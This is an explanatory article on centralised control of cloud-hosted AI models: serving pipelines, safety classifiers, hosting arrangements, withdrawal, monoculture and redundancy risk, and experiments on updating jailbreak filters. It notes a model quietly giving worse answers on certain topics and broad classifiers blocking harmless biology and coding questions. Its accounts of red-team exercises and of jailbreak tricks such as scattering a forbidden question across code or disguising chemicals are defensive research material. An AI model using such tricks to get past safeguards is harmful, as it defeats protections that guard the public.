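# Remote control of cloud-hosted AI models: updating, monitoring, shutdown and the security risks of centralisation

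## How a cloud-hosted model is served and who can change it

Most of the strongest AI models run on servers in large data centres. People use them over the internet, either through a chat page or through software that connects to the model by an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). The model stays in the data centre, so whoever runs the servers can change its safety filters, watch how people use it and switch it off without touching a customer's computer. Because control is centralised, a mistake, a government order or a break-in can also affect every customer at once.

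A model's developer is the company that trained it, its host is the company whose servers run it, and the customer is whoever uses it. The developer and host are often different companies, and then it takes some care to find out what each can do.

### Weights

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which a developer can let others use in limited ways without giving them the file. Offering a model only as a remote service is called cloud-only deployment. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

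The difference matters most when a developer regrets sharing a model, because it cannot recall the file and recipients can pass it to people the developer never approved. Recipients can also retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Holding back part of the package does not help much. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but Shevlane points out that determined users could find a substitute online. There are technical locks for copies on users' own machines, such as licence keys that expire and encrypted weights that perform well only with a secret key, but Shevlane still judged control over such copies "an uphill struggle".

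With a remote service, the developer can require a login, block people who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, but the reasoning about files and services does not depend on the model's capability. It assumes that the developer runs the service, or that whoever runs it will do as the developer asks.

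### The path of a request

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes enough about its systems for readers to trace a single request through them. Suppose an engineer at a bank sends a question about some code to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Each step in handling the request includes some of the model's safeguards. This term covers all measures against harmful use: refusals trained into the model, filters around it and action against accounts. Other developers may arrange the steps differently.

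The server first checks the account. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models, AWS checks the customer's permissions and marketplace subscription, and on some routes a customer must fill in a form before first using an Anthropic model. Blocking an account is the most limited change available, because it stops one customer and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, account termination.

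Next, the request goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that looks for dangerous content and can block it before the main model answers. Because the classifier is separate, its operator can retrain it, replace it or make it stricter without changing the main model's weights. *OneShield* (2025) describes a filtering system with ties to IBM in which the filters run as their own service, and engineers update its code through the usual software review and testing. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) keeps its moderation rules and thresholds in a configuration that the deploying organisation controls, so the organisation can revise the safeguards without retraining and can even replace the underlying model. A change to the filters affects everyone who uses the filtered model, though most of them will notice it only if their requests are close to the threshold for blocking.

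The operator can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, without retraining the model. Anthropic can add instructions automatically while a customer is using the model, when a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

A small change to a system prompt can have wide effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, asking for less wordy answers. Together with other prompt changes, the line made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. It was one of three faulty changes that spring, none of which altered the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's staff at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and their tests did not initially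 reproduce the problems. Anthropic took weeks to trace the problems to its own changes, and customers were in a poor position to do so themselves.

A model then answers the request, but it may not be the one the engineer asked for. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to train a rival model on its answers, the system passed the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time, and acknowledged that the filters also caught harmless requests. Customers who call the API directly must opt in to this fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, if they choose the default setting, Anthropic selects the substitute using a table on its servers, which it can revise without any change to the customer's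 code. The response names the model that produced it, so customers can check whether a switch occurred.

A worse answer from the same model is harder to spot than a refusal, which leaves a trace in the response. At launch, Fable 5 degraded its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic now lists help with competing AI models among its grounds for refusal.

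Two products can share the same weights and differ only in the layers around them. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Replacing the weights is a deeper change because it may alter the answer to any question. The deepest change is withdrawal, which stops the model from answering at all, as happened worldwide to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

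A classifier checks the model's output as the model writes it. Earlier systems judged the question and the answer separately, which left them open to some jailbreaks, or prompts that get a model past its safeguards. For instance, attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's remedy, an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer in batches as it appears, together with the question.

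Hired attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That is roughly half the rate, but two cases are few to estimate a rate from, and the two designs were protecting different Claude models. Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final version works in two stages. A linear probe, which needs very little compute, checks the main model's internal activity for signs of danger, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more thorough check. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, against 0.38% for the previous generation. However, a probe fitted to one set of weights will not simply work on another, so an operator that replaces the model also has to refit part of its safeguards.

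Any filter can also break. The service then either continues without it (fails open) or stops (fails closed), and the operator chooses in advance which will happen.

A refusal looks different to the engineer depending on whether it came from the model or a classifier. If the model declined, the refusal appears as ordinary text, and changing that behaviour means retraining the model or giving it different instructions. If a classifier intervened, the API reports the request as successful but marks the response as a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a company whose alarms count only errors will therefore miss a sudden rise in blocked requests.

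The last part of the serving system is the log. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days, whereas business customers could previously arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic keeps them, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, because a sophisticated attacker can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless. One technique for detecting this summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account. Changing what is logged doesn't change the model's answers, but it changes what the operator knows and therefore which accounts it can later block.

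### The control plane

The control plane is the set of administrative systems that determine which model version, filters and permissions are live across all these parts. The servers that answer requests are separate and follow its settings.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock can change some of the settings that control access to a model. Bedrock has one address for requests and another for settings, including one that governs how long Amazon may keep a customer's data and who may review it. Fable 5 requires human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the model appears as "unavailable" if an account does not permit this, and a single short command makes it available across the account in that region without changing the model itself.

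When Amazon introduced the setting, the security firm Securosis objected that anyone with a suitable key could change how a company's data was handled before its security team had heard of the feature. Amazon lets an organisation lock the setting by policy, but the organisation has to know to do so.

A provider's own control plane presumably works the same way, except that its settings apply to every customer. It could therefore be a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Running many copies of the servers that answer requests gives no protection if every copy carries out the same bad instruction.

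### Hosting arrangements

The phrase "hosted in the cloud" does not specify who controls the model. AWS sells Claude in two ways that look similar on an invoice. In the first, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model, AWS handles logins and billing, and the customer's data may be held outside AWS. Parts of the service may move "under the hood without notice". AWS warns that its standard security audits and certifications do not cover this service.

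The other is Bedrock, where AWS runs everything. AWS copies the developer's model and software into accounts the developer cannot access, so the developer cannot see logs or prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS also does the monitoring. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review traffic the classifiers flag, and it does not share this material with Anthropic. AWS may also suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions.

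Anthropic still has considerable influence over its models on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets rules for its most capable models and applies them on every cloud that offers those models. AWS also shows a blocked request returning a message that cites Anthropic's usage policy. But Anthropic exercises this influence through contracts and the software it delivers, and AWS has to act if Anthropic wants a model on Bedrock changed or removed.

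The division of powers can also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer. By autumn it had stopped the sharing and was doing the review itself. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced for a phased rollout starting in autumn 2026, customers could keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic would operate the automated detection.

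Although Microsoft owns the machines in its Azure cloud, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model there and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) found in Microsoft's documentation that flagged content can leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety staff.

In an isolated deployment, the model runs inside a closed network that the developer cannot enter, such as a classified government cloud. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told a US court it has no view into Claude and no kill switch once the Pentagon deploys it. But a deployment can be classified without being isolated. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI still runs and updates its own classifiers.

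When customers hold a model's weights, the developer can only advise them on how to run it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model for Indian languages, recommends that whoever runs the model should filter inputs and outputs, log the version in use and keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. The developer has no way to check whether they do. Such a model may well run in a commercial data centre behind excellent filters, but whoever deployed it there controls those filters.

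| Arrangement | Can the developer update it? | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer disable it? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the service, on its own or rented servers | Yes | Yes, within its data terms | Yes | Nobody's for routine changes; a landlord's to stay online |
| Another cloud company resells and runs the model, as on Bedrock | By delivering a new version for the cloud company to install | Not directly; on Bedrock, AWS keeps and reviews the records | Only through the cloud company | The cloud company's |
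| Isolated deployment | Only if the network's owner installs the new version | No | No | The network owner's |
| Customer holds the weights, or anyone can download them | It can publish a new version but cannot recall the old one | No | No | Every holder's |

The table lists who can reach the controls, but not how well the controls work. Judging that requires evidence of how fast a new filter or a withdrawal takes effect for all customers, whether it can stop one dangerous use without also stopping the bank's engineer, and whether customers or other outsiders can tell that something has changed. Who decides also matters, because a developer, a cloud company, a court and a government may disagree about whether to use the controls. An intruder who got into the control plane would have the same powers as its rightful operators, over the same number of customers.

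## The theoretical case for and against central control

Most arguments for keeping a frontier model on controlled servers start from the premise that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with the model, and so should keep the power to reverse its decisions. The arguments against are that the people who hold this power may be careless or self-interested, and that their mistakes affect every customer. The main texts date from 2021 to 2025. Some of their claims about what models can do are now outdated, but most of the reasoning does not depend on those claims.

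### Rules that can change after release

Shevlane used the term structured access for services that let people use a model while preventing harmful use and any modification or copying that would get round the controls. A hospital can disclose some facts about a patient and keep others private, but a model's weights are more like a set of instructions with many applications. Shevlane saw "no sweet spot" at which a user would know enough for the good applications and too little for the bad ones. A remote service avoids this problem because the developer can set rules about what the model is used for. A developer that does not want its language model diagnosing patients can vet customers and turn away those building diagnostic tools, instead of removing medicine from the training data. OpenAI set rules of this kind for GPT-3, allowing keyword extraction, forbidding spam and judging some social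 media uses case by case. It could enforce the rules because it could see how customers used the model, and it could change the rules later.

Rules will sometimes turn out to be wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give two reasons why dangers may appear only after release. Testers miss things, and users later find ways to get more out of the same model, for instance by connecting it to other software or letting it work in a loop towards a goal. They want developers to prepare a set of "deployment corrections", which fall into five groups:

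- blocking particular users, or keeping access only for approved ones;
- limiting how much people can use the model, for example with a cap on prompts per hour;
- restricting features, such as fine-tuning or the length of text the model can take into account, and filtering its answers;
- forbidding some uses, such as high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from other software;
- shutting the model down, which can mean anything from withdrawing it from the market to destroying it.

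Milder corrections exist so that a developer rarely needs to withdraw a model. A company that can only leave a model running or withdraw it will probably hesitate longer to act than one that can also halve the hourly usage limit.

In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit and users build self-directed agents, some of which take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again after several months. In another scenario, a rival's model weights leak, and people use that model to write jailbreaks faster than the company can block them. Although its own weights have not leaked, the company withdraws its model from everyone, because attackers could break into approved customers' accounts.

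A developer that can withdraw a model may still choose not to. O'Brien and colleagues expect that withdrawal would reduce the developer's income, damage its reputation and could lead to legal claims, while a less cautious competitor takes its customers. Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built anything on them. The proposed remedies are to write contracts that allow for corrections such as withdrawal, have customers in critical sectors keep a fallback, and decide beforehand who may order a shutdown. These should make withdrawal easier, though O'Brien and colleagues admit that customers may neglect their fallbacks.

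### Cloud companies and vetted customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do in combating money laundering. Governments find it hard to check what AI developers tell them, but frontier models need so many specialised chips that only a few firms can host them. Those firms would secure the models, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers report and, where the law or their own terms require it, cut customers off. They already collect much of the necessary information for billing.

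Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for a cloud company to cut off a customer's account, and noted that companies already do so. They judged that it could not yet cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The paper left out services that offer ready-made models, so that finding applies to customers who rent machines and run their own software. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, it already knows which model it is running. A cloud company therefore has fairly precise control over the models it resells, but it may have to suspend a developer's whole account to stop one model running on rented machines.

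An intermediary is useful only if it will report its customers. Google hosts its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties to developers. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, and suggested outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and antitrust limits on the partnerships. They acknowledged that new duties could keep smaller firms out of the market and give the largest more power, but expected a limited effect on competition because the rules would cover only very large users.

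Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, because a government can order a company that monitors its customers for safety to hand over the data it collects. Heim and colleagues cite US surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The scheme no longer covers customers who move to countries with laxer rules, so it weakens if enough of them leave. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order on which the proposal was built, but the technical argument does not depend on it.

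*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers check who a customer is and what it wants the model for, then watch for signs that the two no longer match, such as a sudden rise in use or a change in who owns the account. Some designs would spare ordinary users most of this vetting. In one, everyone uses the same model, and a permission check starts only when a request touches a dangerous ability. In another, vetted users get the full model at a separate, secured address, while everyone else gets a version without the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 resemble the second design, except that they differ only in their safeguards.

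Shah and colleagues do not expect any single safeguard to hold. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs, but an attacker with a classifier's weights can still fool it easily. Someone using a language model can also split a harmful request into many innocent-looking ones. Shah and colleagues propose combining safeguards because they expect different methods to fail in somewhat different cases, but they note that research on some of these combinations has not measured how much combining them helps.

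Every layer of protection can fail at once if someone steals the model's weights and fine-tunes the safeguards away. Access controls are therefore only as good as the security of the servers. Heim and colleagues thought that cloud security, with enough effort from the customer, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but probably not well-funded, persistent experts.

### Open weights and marginal risk

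Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that a developer cannot take back weights it has published. They ask how much harm publication causes that would not have happened anyway, which they call marginal risk. An analyst using their method identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Of the seven earlier studies they checked, six left at least one step incomplete.

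Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because attackers and defenders already had such tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone, where a commercial service's guardrails do not apply. The judgement about security holes needs revisiting, since it rested partly on the absence of known cases in early 2024 and on models far weaker than today's.

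Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because attackers may easily bypass its safeguards. Attackers who are blocked may also switch to an open-weight model. Suppose a service blocks 90% of would-be attackers, and half of those it blocks then succeed with an open-weight model. The service has prevented 45% of the attacks. Perfect filters would raise the figure only to 50%, and a more capable open release could lower it without any change to the service.

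The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the science, describes a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk, but warns of a "boiling frog" problem. If analysts compare each release only with what came before, every increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% together raise it by 63%. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring releases against it. It also says that better defences across society could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

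Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the method, which is that it covers known risks and leaves out "unknown unknowns". Shevlane's argument is strongest here, because the power to withdraw a model is most useful against dangers that nobody has listed yet. Openness also provides some protection. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer would otherwise have retired, and a hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to anyone or depending on a company that might alter the service. Comparing the two benefits would require knowing how often developers need to recall a model for good reason, and how often they would recall one for a bad reason or by mistake.

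### Monoculture

When many organisations rely on one model, they may all fail at once. This is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exposed many computers at once because they had similar processors.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. Every ranking contains random errors, but the algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

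If two firms hire with the same algorithm, they share one ranking, and the firm that chooses second takes the next candidate on it. If they use separate human evaluators, the second firm gets a new ranking, which may identify a good candidate whom the first ranking misplaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms had used humans.

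The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must still be better on average than that ranking's second choice. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in one ranking and σ₁ is the value of the first candidate in the other. Second, a firm choosing second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

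The harm arises only when the algorithm's advantage is moderate. As its accuracy grows without limit, the shared ranking approaches the true one and the firms hire the two best people in the pool. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss of overall welfare in a hiring market where firms receive advice. It concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture for later work.

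Both papers concern hiring, so their results do not carry over directly to security. Two hospitals that use the same model to summarise patients' notes are not competing for the same candidate. But like employers, they have reason to value an independent second opinion, because a second copy of the model is likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights would help because organisations can adapt an open model in different ways, which may lead to more varied behaviour. But thousands of adapted copies can inherit the same flaw from the original, and nobody can correct them all from one place the way the operator of a central service could.

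### Power over the controls

The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues object that this choice is too consequential for one company to make, because models increasingly affect how people find information and communicate. Shevlane anticipated this objection and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children.

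Shevlane also doubted that giving everybody a model would spread power evenly. People could use it as they liked but would have no say over how others used it, and a community that wanted common rules would have no way to enforce them. Much of the benefit might go to people who were already powerful. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, who cannot ask to monitor their boss in return. With structured access, a developer could refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression.

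The government in the last example might instead order the developer to serve it and refuse its opponents. Outside regulation helps only if the regulator is more trustworthy than the company. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that control over advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Shah and colleagues briefly describe how AI may concentrate power by automating more work, so that someone who means harm needs less help from other people. A coup normally requires soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. A leader who could replace many of them with AI systems would have fewer people to persuade.

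Central hosting keeps a model's dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, but it makes the few who can reach the control plane more important. They could lift the safeguards for themselves while leaving them in place for everyone else, and customers would be unlikely to notice. Publishing the weights would remove much of that advantage, although a group with more computing power could still run more copies. It would also give the same abilities to every other group that wanted to seize power or do damage.

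A compromise is to keep the weights closed and divide the authority over them. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own, and a developer could also require several people, or an outside body, to approve changes to the live safeguards. Each additional approver makes abuse harder but also slows urgent corrections. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the night security team shuts down a misbehaving model without further authorisation. Requiring a second approver would have delayed the shutdown.

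### Redundancy and leakage

Customers who fear an outage may want the same model to be available from several hosts. This makes a complete outage less likely but puts copies of the weights in more places. For illustration, suppose that each host is down 1% of the time and has a 2% chance each year of leaking the weights. The service stops only when all the hosts are down, whereas the developer loses control of the weights if any one of them leaks. If the hosts fail independently, the formulas for n hosts are:

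- share of the time when all are down = qⁿ
- yearly chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here q is 0.01 and p is 0.02.

| Hosts | Share of the time when all are down | The same, per year | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.7 days | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds | 5.9% |

If each of three hosts is independently down 1% of the time and has a 2% chance of a leak each year, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01³), but the yearly chance of at least one leak rises from 2% to 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). Unlike an outage, a leak is permanent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with one host and 45% with three. If the developer is not one of the hosts, its own copy of the model is a fourth target, and the same 2% risk there raises the yearly figure for three hosts to 7.8%.

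Real hosts are seldom independent. They may all run the same release from the developer, rely on the same login service or use the same type of chip. Suppose that a shared component is down 0.1% of the time and accounts for a tenth of each host's downtime. If c is the share of the time when that component is down, and r is the share of the remaining time when a host is down through a fault of its own, then:

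- share of the time when all are down = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

With c at 0.001 and r at about 0.009, all three hosts are down at the same time about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year instead of 32 seconds. Adding more hosts would barely reduce this.

Shared components affect the chance of a leak much less than they affect the share of time that all three hosts are down. If each host has a 2% yearly risk of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is between 2%, if they always leak together, and 6%, if they never do. The share of time that all three are down ranges from one in a million if they fail independently to one in a hundred if they always fail together. A developer that adds hosts can therefore estimate the added risk of a leak fairly well from each host's own risk, but it needs to know what the hosts share to estimate how much reliability it has gained.

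Sharing an update channel is particularly dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders took over a software company's update process and sent malicious code to thousands of users. Adding hosts does not protect against this kind of attack, but using models from different developers offers some protection, though perhaps less than customers hope. Shah and colleagues describe jailbreaks that researchers developed using only open-weight models but that also worked on closed ones.

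The calculation also applies to stacked safeguards. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent, and 10% if the same attacks got past all three.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and the real values can't be derived from theory. Outage records can help in estimating q and c. A realistic value for p is harder to find, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its weights. A filter's miss rate has to be measured by testing it against people who are trying to beat it. The calculations also assume that a developer whose servers are running can make its controls work as intended, and only experiments can show how far that is true.

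## Experiments on updating safeguards and detecting silent changes

Changing a model's filters after release helps only if the new filters separate dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough. Researchers have measured this by paying people to attack filters and by running filters over real traffic. Others have asked whether a customer who sees only a model's answers can tell that the model has changed.

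### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a filter from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and rephrases them or disguises them as known types of jailbreak, and engineers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the question, and the other reads the answer as it appears, estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold. The engineers can cover a new danger by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

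Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version by extracting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, 14% worked against the model's safety training alone, 2% once Anthropic added the question classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

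Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper filter, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it on machine-generated attacks of kinds absent from its training data. The model refused 95% of them with the filter and 14% without it. The filter raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise in refusals was larger for people asking about chemistry. A company could accept these drawbacks, but no paid attacker had tried to beat this filter, and the earlier filter that had withstood paid attackers was too strict to use.

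Cunningham and colleagues later tested practical filters against hired attackers and on real traffic. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
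| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a thorough one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a thorough classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. The security ranking is much less certain, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 per thousand measured for the oldest design. Much of the drop in the refusal rate from the earlier figure of 0.38% to 0.05% probably comes from different thresholds and samples, since the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in this comparison.

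### The price of a stricter filter

Small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly flags 2% stops 99 and blocks about 20,000. The stricter filter therefore blocks about 15,000 more harmless requests to stop four more harmful ones, or about 3,750 for each.

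About one in 54 of the requests blocked by the milder filter is harmful, compared with about one in 203 for the stricter filter, so an operator can't treat a single block as good evidence against a customer. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest design does much better on this measure. It would flag about 500 requests in a million (0.05%), including both correct and mistaken flags, although nobody knows what share of real attacks it catches.

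Whether the stricter filter is worth the extra refusals depends on how serious the harm is and how often attackers can try again. An operator might accept 3,750 needless refusals to stop one request for help with a weapon, but probably not to stop one piece of spam. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. At 1%, it would take 69. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and can reuse a method that works. But each failed attempt leaves a record, so an operator can get more protection from the same filter by closing accounts after repeated blocks.

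### Retraining after an attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers put less effort into building a filter without holes and more into closing holes quickly. For each of six types of jailbreak, they took one successful example, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of it, and retrained a filter on the imitations. On average across three protected models, attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants that the filter had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Retraining without the imitations left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they were included.

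Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but Peng and colleagues used the same collection of conversations to retrain the filter and to measure refusals, which probably understates the increase. They also note that the method suits dangers that build up over many exchanges. Repairing the filter the next day is too late if a single answer can do great damage.

Later systems try to automate the work. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects inputs unlike those in its training data and learns from them. In tests, it needed a median of two updates to block all attacks of a new type. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a live filter sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and gather at least 30 examples. AI agents then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain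 the filter. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little available text, and staff took over. The tests also show that an outdated filter can both miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones. Retraining raised the share of requests for help with gambling that Sangfor's filter caught from 43% to 99%, and cut the share of harmless role-play prompts it flagged from 67% to under 2%.

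These are the company's own figures, and they cover single questions and answers, so they provide little evidence about attacks spread over a long conversation. The time is also counted only from when somebody notices the threat. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six of the new threats, its detector missed two of them completely because the requests looked like ordinary traffic. Sangfor deliberately keeps a person at the start of each round to make it harder for attackers to slip misleading examples into the training data.

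### The revision of Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An unidentified author at seconds0.pages.dev tested it with 120 academic multiple-choice questions, and the filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology. Claude Opus 4.8 answered every one. The test is small, but the result fits Anthropic's account of a deliberately broad filter.

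Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier on 7 August 2026. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to permit more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the new system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still triggered the classifier.

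Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the new filter misses. It said only that the filter would still "generally" react to harmful and dual-use research. A more accurate classifier could produce an 85% drop, but so could a looser threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. A revision can also add refusals. For example, the classifier that Anthropic built for Fable 5's return after its suspension flags harmless coding requests more often.

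### Attackers, traffic and haste

People who attack a filter for a reward stop once they have earned it. Sharma and colleagues rewarded answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to seek better ones. The programme paid out about $95,000 in total, and a government or a large criminal group could spend far more. Anthropic has since said that a bounty programme on its first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. In tests of the design in the table that runs a low-compute check and then a thorough one, no participant found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

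Laboratory prompts are also tidier than real ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran them on harmless prompts that real people had typed. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the model it was protecting. Setting the threshold on real prompts lowered the rate but let through most attacks of some types. The researchers tested small open-weight models. A large provider can calibrate its detectors on its own traffic, which gives it an advantage over a customer who installs a ready-made filter.

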